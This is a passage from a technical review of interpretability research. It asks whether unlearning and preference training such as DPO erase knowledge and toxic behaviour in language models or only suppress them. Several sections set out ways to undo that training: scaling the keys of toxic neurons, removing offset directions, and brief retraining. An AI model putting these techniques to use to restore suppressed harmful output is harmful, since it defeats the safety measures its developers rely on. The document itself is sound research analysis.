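Recovering knowledge with one method shows that the model retained it, but failing to recover it doesn't show that training removed it, because another method might succeed. A linear probe may miss what a generative decoder finds. Backup components may keep a refusal in place after ablation, and ablating a badly chosen direction may remove the facts along with the flag that marks them as sensitive. A short retraining run may end before the knowledge reappears.

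Recovering an answer is evidence that the model knows it only if the method didn't supply it. A decoder might have learned the answer from related questions, retraining data might imply it, and interchange brings in activity from a run that already contained it. If interchange makes the model answer "Paris" to a prompt about the Colosseum, that shows nothing about what the model knows of the Colosseum. A correct date with three correct names is also much stronger evidence than a correct yes or no, which could easily be a guess.

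A method's failure to recover knowledge is stronger evidence of removal when the same method has worked elsewhere. Suppose a retraining procedure restores the facts in a model that merely refuses to give them, but restores no more in a model that has undergone unlearning than in a control model never trained on those facts. The contrast is evidence that unlearning removed the facts, but that evidence is limited to the procedure and the set of questions used.

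Frank arranges evidence about a concept on a ladder with four levels:

1. Separability: a probe distinguishes the training prompts.
2. Generalisation: a probe trained on some categories works on a category it has not seen.
3. Causal intervention: altering the activity along the direction changes what the model does.
4. Failure analysis: the errors that follow show what else the direction carried.

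The fourth level is the least common but the most useful for this question. After the same intervention, two models may both stop refusing, but one may answer with accurate history and the other with a description of Pearl Harbor. A count of refusals would treat these as the same result. The ladder ranks experiments only by how well they link a direction to behaviour, so an experiment could reach the third level with a flag for political content and still leave open whether the model knows any history. A decoder for the historical facts themselves, tested on held-out data, would reach only the second level but provide more evidence on that point.

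| Instrument | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, scored on its training prompts | Almost nothing when prompts are fewer than dimensions | Whether the model encodes the concept at all |
| Linear probe on held-out topics, with controls | The activity contains a general signal for the concept | Whether the model uses the signal; whether it knows the facts |
| Decoder trained to produce the facts | Specific knowledge is still in the activity, if the decoder beats one on a never-trained model | Whether the knowledge reaches the output; if the decoder fails, whether a better one would succeed |
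| Exact removal ($\alpha = 1$) | The behaviour depends on activity along the direction | What else the direction carries; whether backups hide a larger effect |
| Steering ($\alpha > 1$) | The direction can control the behaviour; correct details in the new answer show retained knowledge | Whether the model normally relies on that direction |
| Output attribution | Which components push directly towards refusing or answering | Components that act through later ones; causation |
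| Activation interchange | A component's activity on one prompt can shift behaviour on another | Whether the shift uses the normal pathway; whether it changes the final answer |
| Relearning with a never-trained control | Knowledge survived in the weights, if the model relearns faster or further than the control | Where the knowledge is and what kept it hidden; if nothing returns, whether longer or different training would recover it |

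## Artificial tasks where the right answer is known

A relearning test needs a control model that was never trained on the concept, and training one takes very little compute when the network has only a few million weights. If researchers also write the training data, they know which rules the model learned and can check whether each one survives further training.

### Wrapped abilities

In 2023, Jain and colleagues trained a transformer with about three million weights on strings of a's, b's and c's from an artificial grammar. It learned five kinds of task, including counting how often a letter occurs in the last 40 positions. In one version, 99.9% of the counting exercises were about a's and 0.1% were about b's. The trained model counted a's perfectly and counted b's correctly 27% of the time.

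The researchers then fine-tuned it only on counting b's, using rigged strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. A model can solve these by learning to count b's, or by counting a's and adding one. After 10,000 steps at the lowest learning rate, the model gave the right number of b's for 99.9% of rigged strings and for none of the ordinary ones, so it was evidently counting a's and adding one. When asked to count a's in ordinary strings, it was right only 2.3% of the time. Someone who saw only its answers would think it could no longer count a's, but it was still counting them to answer about b.

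To find what was blocking the old answer, Jain and colleagues looked for neurons whose removal should most reduce the error on counting a's. Deleting 5 to 15 of these neurons, the "wrapper", restored the ability, and accuracy on b fell correspondingly. The search used the correct answers, but deleting neurons is very unlikely to create a counting routine that wasn't already there. The team also tested networks that a tool called Tracr had compiled from a short program for counting a's. After these networks were fine-tuned on rigged strings, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60%. The pruned networks still gave a range of numbers, so the improvement didn't come from always giving the same answer.

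Linear probes could also still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model. Their accuracy dropped clearly only when b had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was ten times higher. This result would be weak evidence on its own, because even an untrained attention head that averages over positions passes on rough letter frequencies.

 

Changing the wording of the request gave stronger evidence that the model could still count a's after fine-tuning. In another version of the task, pretraining used three markers for "count", two of which appeared only with the letter a. Fine-tuning on b used the third. The model then failed to count a's when given the third marker but still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided b had been common enough in pretraining.

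Retraining gave less uniform results. When b had been common in pretraining, the fine-tuned model relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. When b had been rare, it needed about 3,000. The control, a model that had learned to count only b's, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The model that had rarely seen b in pretraining was therefore only modestly faster than the control, and its old ability had seemed the most thoroughly lost.

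This training weakened the ability to count a's only as a side effect. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained models to give the number of b's whenever a prompt asked for the number of a's. Probes still detected the correct number, and retraining restored the ability about as quickly as before.

In a test closer to ordinary language, they used models with 91 million weights trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with labels such as "twist" and "bad ending". They tried to delete the ability to write a twist. One method only filtered out stories with twists. A second also relabelled another feature, foreshadowing, as "twist", and a third paired the instruction to write a twist with stories that had none. The researchers then retrained each model on stories with twists. The table shows the share of generated stories that an automatic classifier judged to contain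 a twist, for models fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists filtered out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtered, foreshadowing relabelled as twist | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtered, twist requested but absent | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control, never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

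Filtering alone barely counts as suppression, since 44% of the stories still had a twist. Only the models trained on unfulfilled requests dropped to the control's level, and after 30 steps of retraining, 56% of their stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. The percentages are noisy (one row goes from 88% to 50% and back to 75%), but the error on twist stories supports the same conclusion, because the control's error never fell as low as the other models'.

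The abilities survived only because the training steps were small. A compiled network recovered its counting routine after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but not at 0.1. Another compiled program found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and reading off one position. Fine-tuning it to read a different position damaged the sorting at every learning rate except the lowest, 0.0001. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities", which holds for the low learning rates that developers normally use. Their experiments don't show what happens when small steps continue for a very long time.

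### A grammar in layers

Luo and colleagues took up that question in November 2026 with a grammar that builds each sequence as a tree. The tree starts with one of 24 symbols, which a rule replaces with a pair of symbols. Each of those is replaced with a pair in turn, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. The model receives only these tokens. Every symbol has six interchangeable rules, or synonyms, at each level, so the grammar can produce about 11 trillion sequences. No pair belongs to two symbols at the same level, so each sequence has exactly one tree, and the researchers can tell which rule produced every part of it.

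They pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this grammar for a million steps. Then they deleted three of the six rules for each symbol and continued training on sequences generated from the remaining rules. This further training introduced no new rules and no penalty for using the deleted ones.

A language with four sentences is enough to show how a model can stop writing a form that it can still read. The sentences are *ab sun*, *cd sun*, *ba moon* and *dc moon*. The first word spells a hidden symbol, which determines the last word. DAY can be spelled *ab* or *cd*, and NIGHT can be spelled *ba* or *dc*. Fine-tuning uses only *ab sun* and *ba moon*.

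Suppose one number in the network, $b$, sets its preference for the kept spellings, so that it writes a deleted spelling with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{b}}$$

After pretraining, $b = 0$ and $p = 1/2$. Suppose also that on reading *cd* the network computes a number $r$, which is 1 after pretraining, and predicts *sun* as long as $r$ is positive. Every fine-tuning sentence has a kept spelling, so every step raises $b$. At $b = 5$, the model writes a deleted spelling 0.7% of the time. No fine-tuning sentence contains *cd*, so fine-tuning doesn't consistently raise or lower $r$. The model has almost stopped writing *cd*, but it still continues with *sun* when someone else writes *cd*.

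Luo and colleagues measured the equivalents of these abilities separately:

- For generation, they had the model write 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint, worked out the tree behind each and counted how often it used a deleted rule.
- For representation, they replaced a kept rule in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal activity on the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the model treats the synonyms alike, as it should treat *ab* and *cd*.
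- For use in context, they wrote the earlier part of a sequence with deleted rules and measured how well the model predicted a last token that followed the kept ones.

The share of deleted rules in the model's writing fell from one half to near zero early in fine-tuning. The similarity between synonyms stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, and so did the model's ability to use deleted rules in context. Both then began to decline at about the same time. A linear probe trained only on kept rules to identify symbols gave the same result when tested on deleted ones.

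The change also appeared when the model wrote freely. The researchers gave it the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and let it write the second half. For a long time, it used the kept rules almost entirely and its half usually fitted the first, so it could still process the deleted rules without using them in its own writing. Much later, its second halves often failed to fit, but this hardly ever happened when the first half used only kept rules.

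### Why writing and reading fade at different rates

The optimiser in these experiments, Adam, rescales each update so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, however large or small the gradient is. If successive steps point the same way, a weight has moved about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If their signs vary at random, most of the movement cancels and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

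$$t_{\text{steady}} = \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} = \frac{D^2}{\eta^2}$$

In the four-sentence language, $b$ moves steadily. The number $r$ depends on weights that the network also uses for *ab* and *ba*, and these keep shifting slightly because every batch of training data is different. We can model $r$ as taking random steps of size $\eta$, and count reading as in danger once the typical displacement of $r$ reaches 1, which is enough to bring $r$ down to 0.

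| Learning rate | Steps until $b = 5$ and writing has almost stopped | Steps until reading is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the learning rate is ten times lower, the model takes ten times as long to stop writing the concept and a hundred times as long to lose the ability to read it. The period in which it can still read the concept but no longer writes it therefore grows, both in absolute terms and relative to the time suppression takes.

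Luo and colleagues tested this at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate made the generation curves coincide, and multiplying it by the learning rate squared made the representation curves coincide. Late in training, the distance between the model's weights and their pretrained values also grew roughly as $\sqrt{t}$, as expected under random movement.

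The curves could match even if continued pressure against the deleted rules eventually damages their representations. To test this, the researchers changed the training objective to ignore any wrong token that was already very improbable. The model's use of deleted rules then stopped falling and settled at a low level, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. This is good evidence that the loss comes from accumulated noise and would occur even without continued pressure against the rules.

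Their explanation of the fast part is less complete. Suppression started with the rules that produce the tokens and moved up to the top of the tree. The time for level $\ell$ grew as $k^{\ell/2}$, where $k$ is the number of rules kept, so with three kept rules, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. The researchers attribute the slowdown to a weaker training signal at higher levels. The signal is the difference between the old and new probabilities of the next token, and a higher rule affects that token through more intermediate choices, which dilute the difference. But their derivation of the formula treats the model's internal features as fixed. When they trained a version of the network with fixed features, it matched the real one only at the lowest level. Why the formula also works for the higher levels is an open problem.

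### Settings that change what is lost

If random movement away from the pretrained weights destroys representations, then anything that restrains or adds to that movement should change how long they last. Luo and colleagues tried two additions to each training step. Writing $\theta$ for a weight, $\theta_0$ for its pretrained value and $\lambda$ for the strength of the addition, they are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda(\theta_0 - \theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

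The one on the left pulls the weight back towards its pretrained value. The one on the right is weight decay, which is standard in many training recipes and pulls the weight towards zero. Either takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to have its full effect, which is 100,000 steps when $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

Neither a pull towards the pretrained weights nor weight decay changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules. A weak pull delayed the loss of the rules' representation, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run. Weight decay made the model lose the representation sooner whenever $1/(\eta\lambda)$ was shorter than the time noise alone would have taken to remove it. Two models can therefore stop producing something equally quickly and completely, yet one may keep the representation while the other loses it because of a training setting unrelated to the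 content. Preference training often includes a penalty for departing from the original model, but the penalty usually applies to the model's outputs and not directly to its weights.

Slow relearning can mean that suppression is strong, even when the representation is intact. Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning, trained them on the full grammar again and counted the steps until the deleted rules returned. Between the fast and slow timescales, the model relearned rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. At the lowest level it was always slower than a new network, because it first had to undo a strong preference against the deleted rules. Relearning also began to slow down while the linear probe was still almost perfect. By the end of fine-tuning, when the representations were gone, the model relearned only the rules at the very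 top faster than a new network did. These results come from a single training run.

### English and French

For the bilingual experiment, Luo and colleagues took about 850,000 English and French web documents, machine-translated every sentence into the other language, and rebuilt each document by choosing the language of each sentence at random. They trained a transformer with 34 million weights on these documents for 100,000 steps, or 3.28 billion tokens, and then on English alone for another 100,000 steps.

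The model had almost stopped writing French by about step 100, but until then a relevant French context helped it predict the next sentence as much as an English one did. The benefit of the French context then shrank, and by the end it was almost as small as in a model that had never seen French.

The model never trained on French also served as the control for relearning. At step 100, the bilingual model could still recover French immediately, but from step 1,000 onwards it needed nearly as much training as the control. Both learned French faster than a network starting from random weights, presumably because knowing English helps with French. The pattern also held for a model that kept French and lost English, and for English paired with Turkish, which has a very different syntax. However, each case rests on a single fine-tuning run.

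The gap between the two timescales is much narrower in the bilingual model than in the grammar, where the researchers followed fine-tuning for up to ten times the length of pretraining. The bilingual model had lost most of its advantage in relearning French after 1,000 steps, which is about 33 million tokens, or 1% of the length of pretraining. Losing a representation doesn't necessarily take an impractically long training run, at least in a small model that never sees the old material again.

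### From small models to alignment training

The fast loss of access also occurs in other tasks. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained it on questions about half of the old material and tested it on the other half, where its accuracy returned to nearly 100%. When they did the same at the end of the new training, accuracy still reached 96%. The model could not have worked out an invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it must have kept those facts.

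Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a mechanism for this kind of collapse. In a small transformer, learning new facts shifted the internal activity for all the old facts in a common direction that favoured the new answers. Subtracting the shared part of the change from the model's output scores removed the collapse and left only a slow decline. This shared shift resembles the offset in the bypass account. It also partly reversed once the model had learned the new facts, so recall of the old ones improved without retraining on them.

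A similar collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. The model recovered much of its old knowledge unaided after training on invented people, but not after training on real products and their manufacturers. In the second case, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This test is much more realistic than counting letters, but it covers only one model.

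The cause of the slow loss may vary with the training data. Luo and colleagues attribute it to noise in training, in an experiment where the model had no new rules to learn. In the experiments of Palit and colleagues, the model had new facts to learn, and each old fact drifted towards the answers of the new facts that most resembled it. Larger models do not always show a clear separation of timescales. Luo and colleagues found one only "in limited cases" when they fine-tuned two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use only one style of indentation or text formatting.

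All these experiments use supervised fine-tuning on examples that don't depend on the model's output. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so the training data changes as the model does. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that this drift can overwrite abilities learned in pretraining or earlier in the same run, even when the set of prompts stays fixed. Long reinforcement learning could therefore do more lasting damage than the fast suppression in these small models suggests.

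The largest difference from alignment training is that the deleted rules and the French sentences disappeared from the data. Refusal training instead repeatedly shows the model sensitive requests paired with refusals. The equivalent in the four-sentence language would be to keep training on *cd* with a new ending. The network would still need to recognise *cd*, so training would correct any drift that made it fail, but nothing would protect the link it had learned between *cd* and its old meaning, *sun*. If the same holds in large models, the ability to recognise a sensitive topic should last longer than the facts about it.

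Results from an artificial version of refusal fit the first half of that prediction. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a grammar in which a request combines a task with an object, so that "design" is safe with "bicycle" and unsafe with "bomb". They trained models to answer safe combinations and give an empty response to unsafe ones. Supervised training, preference training and unlearning all made small changes to the MLP weights. These changes acted mainly on unsafe requests and moved the model's activity on them away from its activity on safe ones, so the network separated the two more sharply than before.

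## Toxic language after preference training

GPT-2 learned insults and obscenities from ordinary web text. In 2024, Lee and colleagues used preference training to make GPT2-medium less toxic, then examined what had changed inside the model. The bypass account began with their explanation. Later experiments support its claim that the components producing toxic text remain after training, but not its claim about how training suppresses them.

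### Training on pairs of answers

Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. In the older approach, developers first fit a reward model to human judgements and then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

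Here $r$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalizes departures from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that the same optimum has a much simpler loss, with no separate reward model. For each prompt, the training data contain a preferred answer $y_+$ and a worse one $y_-$. The loss is

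$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}$$

The margin $m$ starts at 0 and grows as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Each pair changes the weights in proportion to $1/(1+e^{\beta m})$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Lee and colleagues used, this factor falls to 0.1 when $m$ is about 22. For two answers of 20 tokens each, a margin of 22 requires only a threefold change in relative probability per token.

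The loss depends only on the probabilities of the two texts. Training could therefore lower the loss equally well by deleting the model's obscene vocabulary or by making that vocabulary harder to trigger.

### Finding toxicity in GPT-2

To find where GPT-2 represents toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, holding out a tenth for testing. The probe used the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment, and classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly.

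They then checked that the direction affects what the model writes. They gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts meant to provoke extremely toxic text and scored its continuations with Perspective, an automated classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.245.

Next they picked the 128 neurons (key-value pairs) in the MLP blocks whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. One, in layer 19, makes swear words, "garbage" and "trash" more likely. Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting the layer-19 neuron's value vector alone from the last layer lowered toxicity to 0.305.

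For DPO, they built 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation in each pair was the one GPT-2 found most likely. They generated the toxic one with GPT-2 as well, using another technique to shift its activity towards whatever their probe scored as toxic. Validation loss stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs.

DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 and did little harm to the model's general writing. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Obscenities remained among the model's predictions, though. Before training, the most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was a swear word. DPO moved "work" into first place, and the swear word dropped to third.

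### How small shifts add up

Every weight matrix and vector in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons. These neurons could still write toxic words into the residual stream, but they fired less. Lee and colleagues compared the two models' residual streams just before the layer-19 MLP block and found that training had shifted the stream in a consistent direction across prompts (the learned offset).

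Much of the offset came from value vectors in earlier layers, even though these had moved in the opposite direction to it. GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, turns a negative input into a small negative activation instead of zero, and most neurons are in this state most of the time. A neuron's activation multiplies its value vector, so when the activation is negative, a change to the value vector enters the residual stream with its sign reversed.

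Some invented numbers show how this can silence a toxic neuron with key $k$. Suppose that $k \cdot x = 1.5$ in the original model. GeLU turns this into 1.40, so the neuron adds 1.40 times its value vector to the stream. There are more than 70,000 neurons in the earlier layers. Let training shift the value vectors of 10,000 of them, each by a tiny amount whose dot product with $k$ is 0.002, and let each of these neurons idle at −0.1. Together they change $k \cdot x$ by

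$$10{,}000 \times (-0.1) \times 0.002 = -2$$

Now $k \cdot x = -0.5$, and GeLU gives −0.15. The neuron used to promote toxic words strongly and now makes them slightly less likely, although its key and value have not changed. If some other text fully activates one of those 10,000 neurons, the change to that neuron's value vector adds only about 0.002 to $k \cdot x$. Training can therefore suppress toxic text with very little effect on everything else.

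There is also a mathematical reason to expect an offset. If $h$ is the model's final activity and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the output vectors of two possible next tokens, then

$$\log \pi(a \mid x) - \log \pi(b \mid x) = h \cdot (u_a - u_b)$$

For any prompt, moving $h$ along $u_a - u_b$ raises token $a$ over token $b$. *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from this identity and approximates the effect of DPO as adding one fixed direction to the model's activations. The identity holds for one pair of tokens at the last layer, but training on thousands of pairs mixes many such directions.

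Lee and colleagues measured the offset on prompts meant to provoke toxic text, so their results don't show whether it is just as large when the model continues harmless text such as a recipe. If it is, that would favour bypass over routing.

### Reactivating the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues then tried to undo the training. They took the seven neurons whose value vectors best matched the probe and multiplied their keys by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the level of the original GPT-2, and perplexity stayed at 23.3.

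Lee and colleagues describe this as enlarging the keys' activation regions, but the arithmetic only partly supports that description. Multiplying a key by ten also multiplies $k \cdot x$ by ten, but can't change its sign. The invented neuron at −0.5 would go to −5, where GeLU is practically zero, so it would stay off. A neuron that still fired weakly, at $k \cdot x = 0.2$, would increase its output from 0.12 to 1.95. GPT-2's neurons also have a bias, a constant that the formula leaves out, and if the bias is negative, a larger key can switch on some silent neurons too. But part of the recovered toxicity, and possibly most of it, may come from amplifying neurons that the offset had weakened without silencing.

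The experiment also needs a control, because scaling the keys could add toxicity without undoing the training. Lee and colleagues don't report scaling the same seven keys in the original GPT-2. If doing so had raised that model's toxicity from 0.453 to 0.70, the trained model, at 0.458 after scaling, would still be 0.24 lower. That is almost exactly the gap DPO created, so the suppression would be intact. If scaling had instead left the original model near 0.45, the result would be much better evidence that scaling cancelled DPO's effect. Without this control, the result shows only that the seven value vectors can still produce toxic text in the trained model.

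Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tested the offset more directly. In each layer, they took the difference between the original and DPO-trained models' average activity on toxic text, then removed the activity along that direction. They also briefly retrained the DPO models on either ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones.

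| Toxicity score | GPT2-medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| After DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| Offset direction removed | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Retrained on ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.304 |
| Retrained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0.237 | 0.304 |

Removing the direction restored about a third of the lost toxicity in GPT-2 and almost none in Gemma. Removal doesn't return the activity to its original value, so the test may understate the offset's role. Still, a single fixed offset per layer seems to be a poor description of how DPO changed Gemma.

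Retraining gives better evidence that the ability survived. Retraining Gemma on harmless text restored a quarter of the lost toxicity, as much as retraining on toxic text did. Harmless text can't have taught the model to be offensive. However, toxicity recovered only partially in both models. The researchers' own method trains a model until a small classifier can no longer tell its activity on toxic text from its activity on harmless text. After this training, retraining GPT2-medium on the ten toxic examples still raised its toxicity from 0.206 to 0.294.

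### The toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, revisited the original explanation in four models, including GPT2-medium. Their team included Andrew Lee, the original study's first author. They used the same training pairs and 1,199 prompts but a different toxicity classifier, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

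Their main test was a form of activation interchange between two models instead of two prompts. They ran the original model but set selected neurons to their average activations in the DPO-trained model. Changing only the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe reproduced 24% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. If DPO worked by quietening toxic neurons, changing those neurons alone should have reproduced most of the drop.

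The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation times the dot product of its value vector and the probe's direction. If the dot product is negative, the value vector is "anti-toxic" and lowers the odds of toxic words. Activations can also be negative, so a neuron's contribution can fall in four ways. In this invented example, the dot product is 1 for toxic vectors and −1 for anti-toxic ones.

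| Value vector | Activation before and after DPO | Contribution before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.80, then 0.70 | 0.80, then 0.70 |
| Toxic | −0.05, then −0.08 | −0.05, then −0.08 |
| Anti-toxic | 0.40, then 0.50 | −0.40, then −0.50 |
| Anti-toxic | −0.10, then −0.06 | 0.10, then 0.06 |
| Total | | 0.45, then 0.18 |

Lee and colleagues considered only neurons like the one in the first row. In Llama, each of the four groups makes up about a quarter of the neurons whose contribution fell. In GPT-2, where 87% of all neurons have negative activations, the two groups with negative activations make up 90% of the neurons whose contribution fell.

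Yang and colleagues transplanted the groups into the original models one after another, with these toxicity scores:

| Activations taken from the DPO model | GPT2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Toxic, positive activation | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
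| Also anti-toxic, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Also toxic, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO itself | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

In GPT-2 and Mistral, the four groups of neurons together reduced toxicity more than DPO did. The researchers had selected only neurons whose contributions to toxicity fell, which helps explain the result. Between 52% and 58% of each model's neurons shifted against toxicity and the rest shifted towards it, so DPO's overall effect is the small difference between these opposing shifts. Transplanting only the neurons that shifted towards toxicity raised Llama's score from 0.496 to 0.536.

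There are four groups by definition, because the value vector and the activation can each have two signs. Since the value vectors barely changed, a neuron's contribution could fall only if its activation changed. This explains why Yang and colleagues observe that toxic neurons in these groups became less active and anti-toxic ones more active. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and its change in activation was almost zero, at most 0.004.

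A further experiment avoids this circularity because it uses nothing from the DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe in each group and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, and GPT-2's fell to 0.203. The edits also reduced text quality somewhat. In Llama, a measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia text dropped from 0.225 to 0.196. The experiment shows that many tiny shifts are enough to suppress toxic text, but it doesn't prove that DPO needs so many.

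*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) suggests that DPO's effect may depend on fewer neurons. In versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, transplanting the roughly 20,000 neurons with the largest activation changes (3% to 6% of each model's neurons) recovered over 90% of DPO's effect on safety. The study selected neurons by the size of the change, not by their alignment with toxicity, and it tested safety more generally. But 20,000 is still nearly eighty times 256, so the result doesn't support the idea that a handful of toxic neurons produce the effect.

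Lee and colleagues were right that an offset keeps toxic neurons in GPT-2 from firing, but most of the reduction in toxicity comes from thousands of other neurons. These write slightly less toxic and slightly more anti-toxic content into the residual stream, which affects the output directly. The claim that the toxic machinery survives training still holds, since value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 in all four models. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked". They infer this from the small, scattered changes and did not retrain the models to test it, but the partial recoveries in GPT2-medium and Gemma 2B also suggest it.

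### Why the weights barely moved

Lee and colleagues conjecture that DPO made small changes in many places because it penalises departures from the original model's outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, which might be why Jain and colleagues found localised wrappers in their artificial tasks. But training can change a model's weights a lot without changing its outputs much, so a penalty on outputs doesn't necessarily keep the weights close to their old values.

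A more mundane explanation is that training was short and the learning rate was low. Training on 6,000 pairs, four per update, takes about 1,500 updates, and the learning rate was one millionth. The optimiser, RMSprop, scales its steps much as Adam does, so a weight could move by roughly 0.0015 at most, with or without a penalty.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt, with and without a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Training left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, left 86.5% of the weights unchanged in a Llama model.

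The training text mattered far more. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 95.2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Earlier supervised training had already brought both models close to the preference data. When the data were unlike the model's own output, DPO left only about 7% unchanged, despite the same kind of penalty. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best answers left 91% unchanged. This could also explain the GPT-2 result, because GPT-2 had generated the preferred continuations itself.

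Counting unchanged weights is a crude measure, and it doesn't measure toxicity. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that the 16-bit format in which most models store their weights rounds away any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, so some weights counted as unchanged did receive small updates. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only exaggerates a real tendency of reinforcement learning to avoid changing certain weights, and in its theory the penalty still helps produce that tendency.

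Evidence from outputs is also mixed. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models take on subjects such as immigration. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, barely changed them, which the study attributes to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. But SimPO, which has no reference model, also changed them less than DPO did. The penalty may well help keep changes small, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason.

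### Other training methods and other pairs

Small changes to weights can still alter a representation. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six preference methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using general judgements of answer quality instead of toxicity. Most internal features remained after every method. A linear probe separated better answers from worse ones about as well after PPO and SimPO as before, and more accurately after GRPO and KTO. It did worse after DPO in the Llama and Qwen models, apparently because DPO rotated some of the features involved. Neither GPT-2 study had emphasised this mild form of reshaping.

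The comparison is a limited test of the offset. Sinha and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention matrices, so the MLP value vectors, the source of much of the offset in GPT-2, could not change. They also did not intervene on the altered features to find out which ones affect the models' answers.

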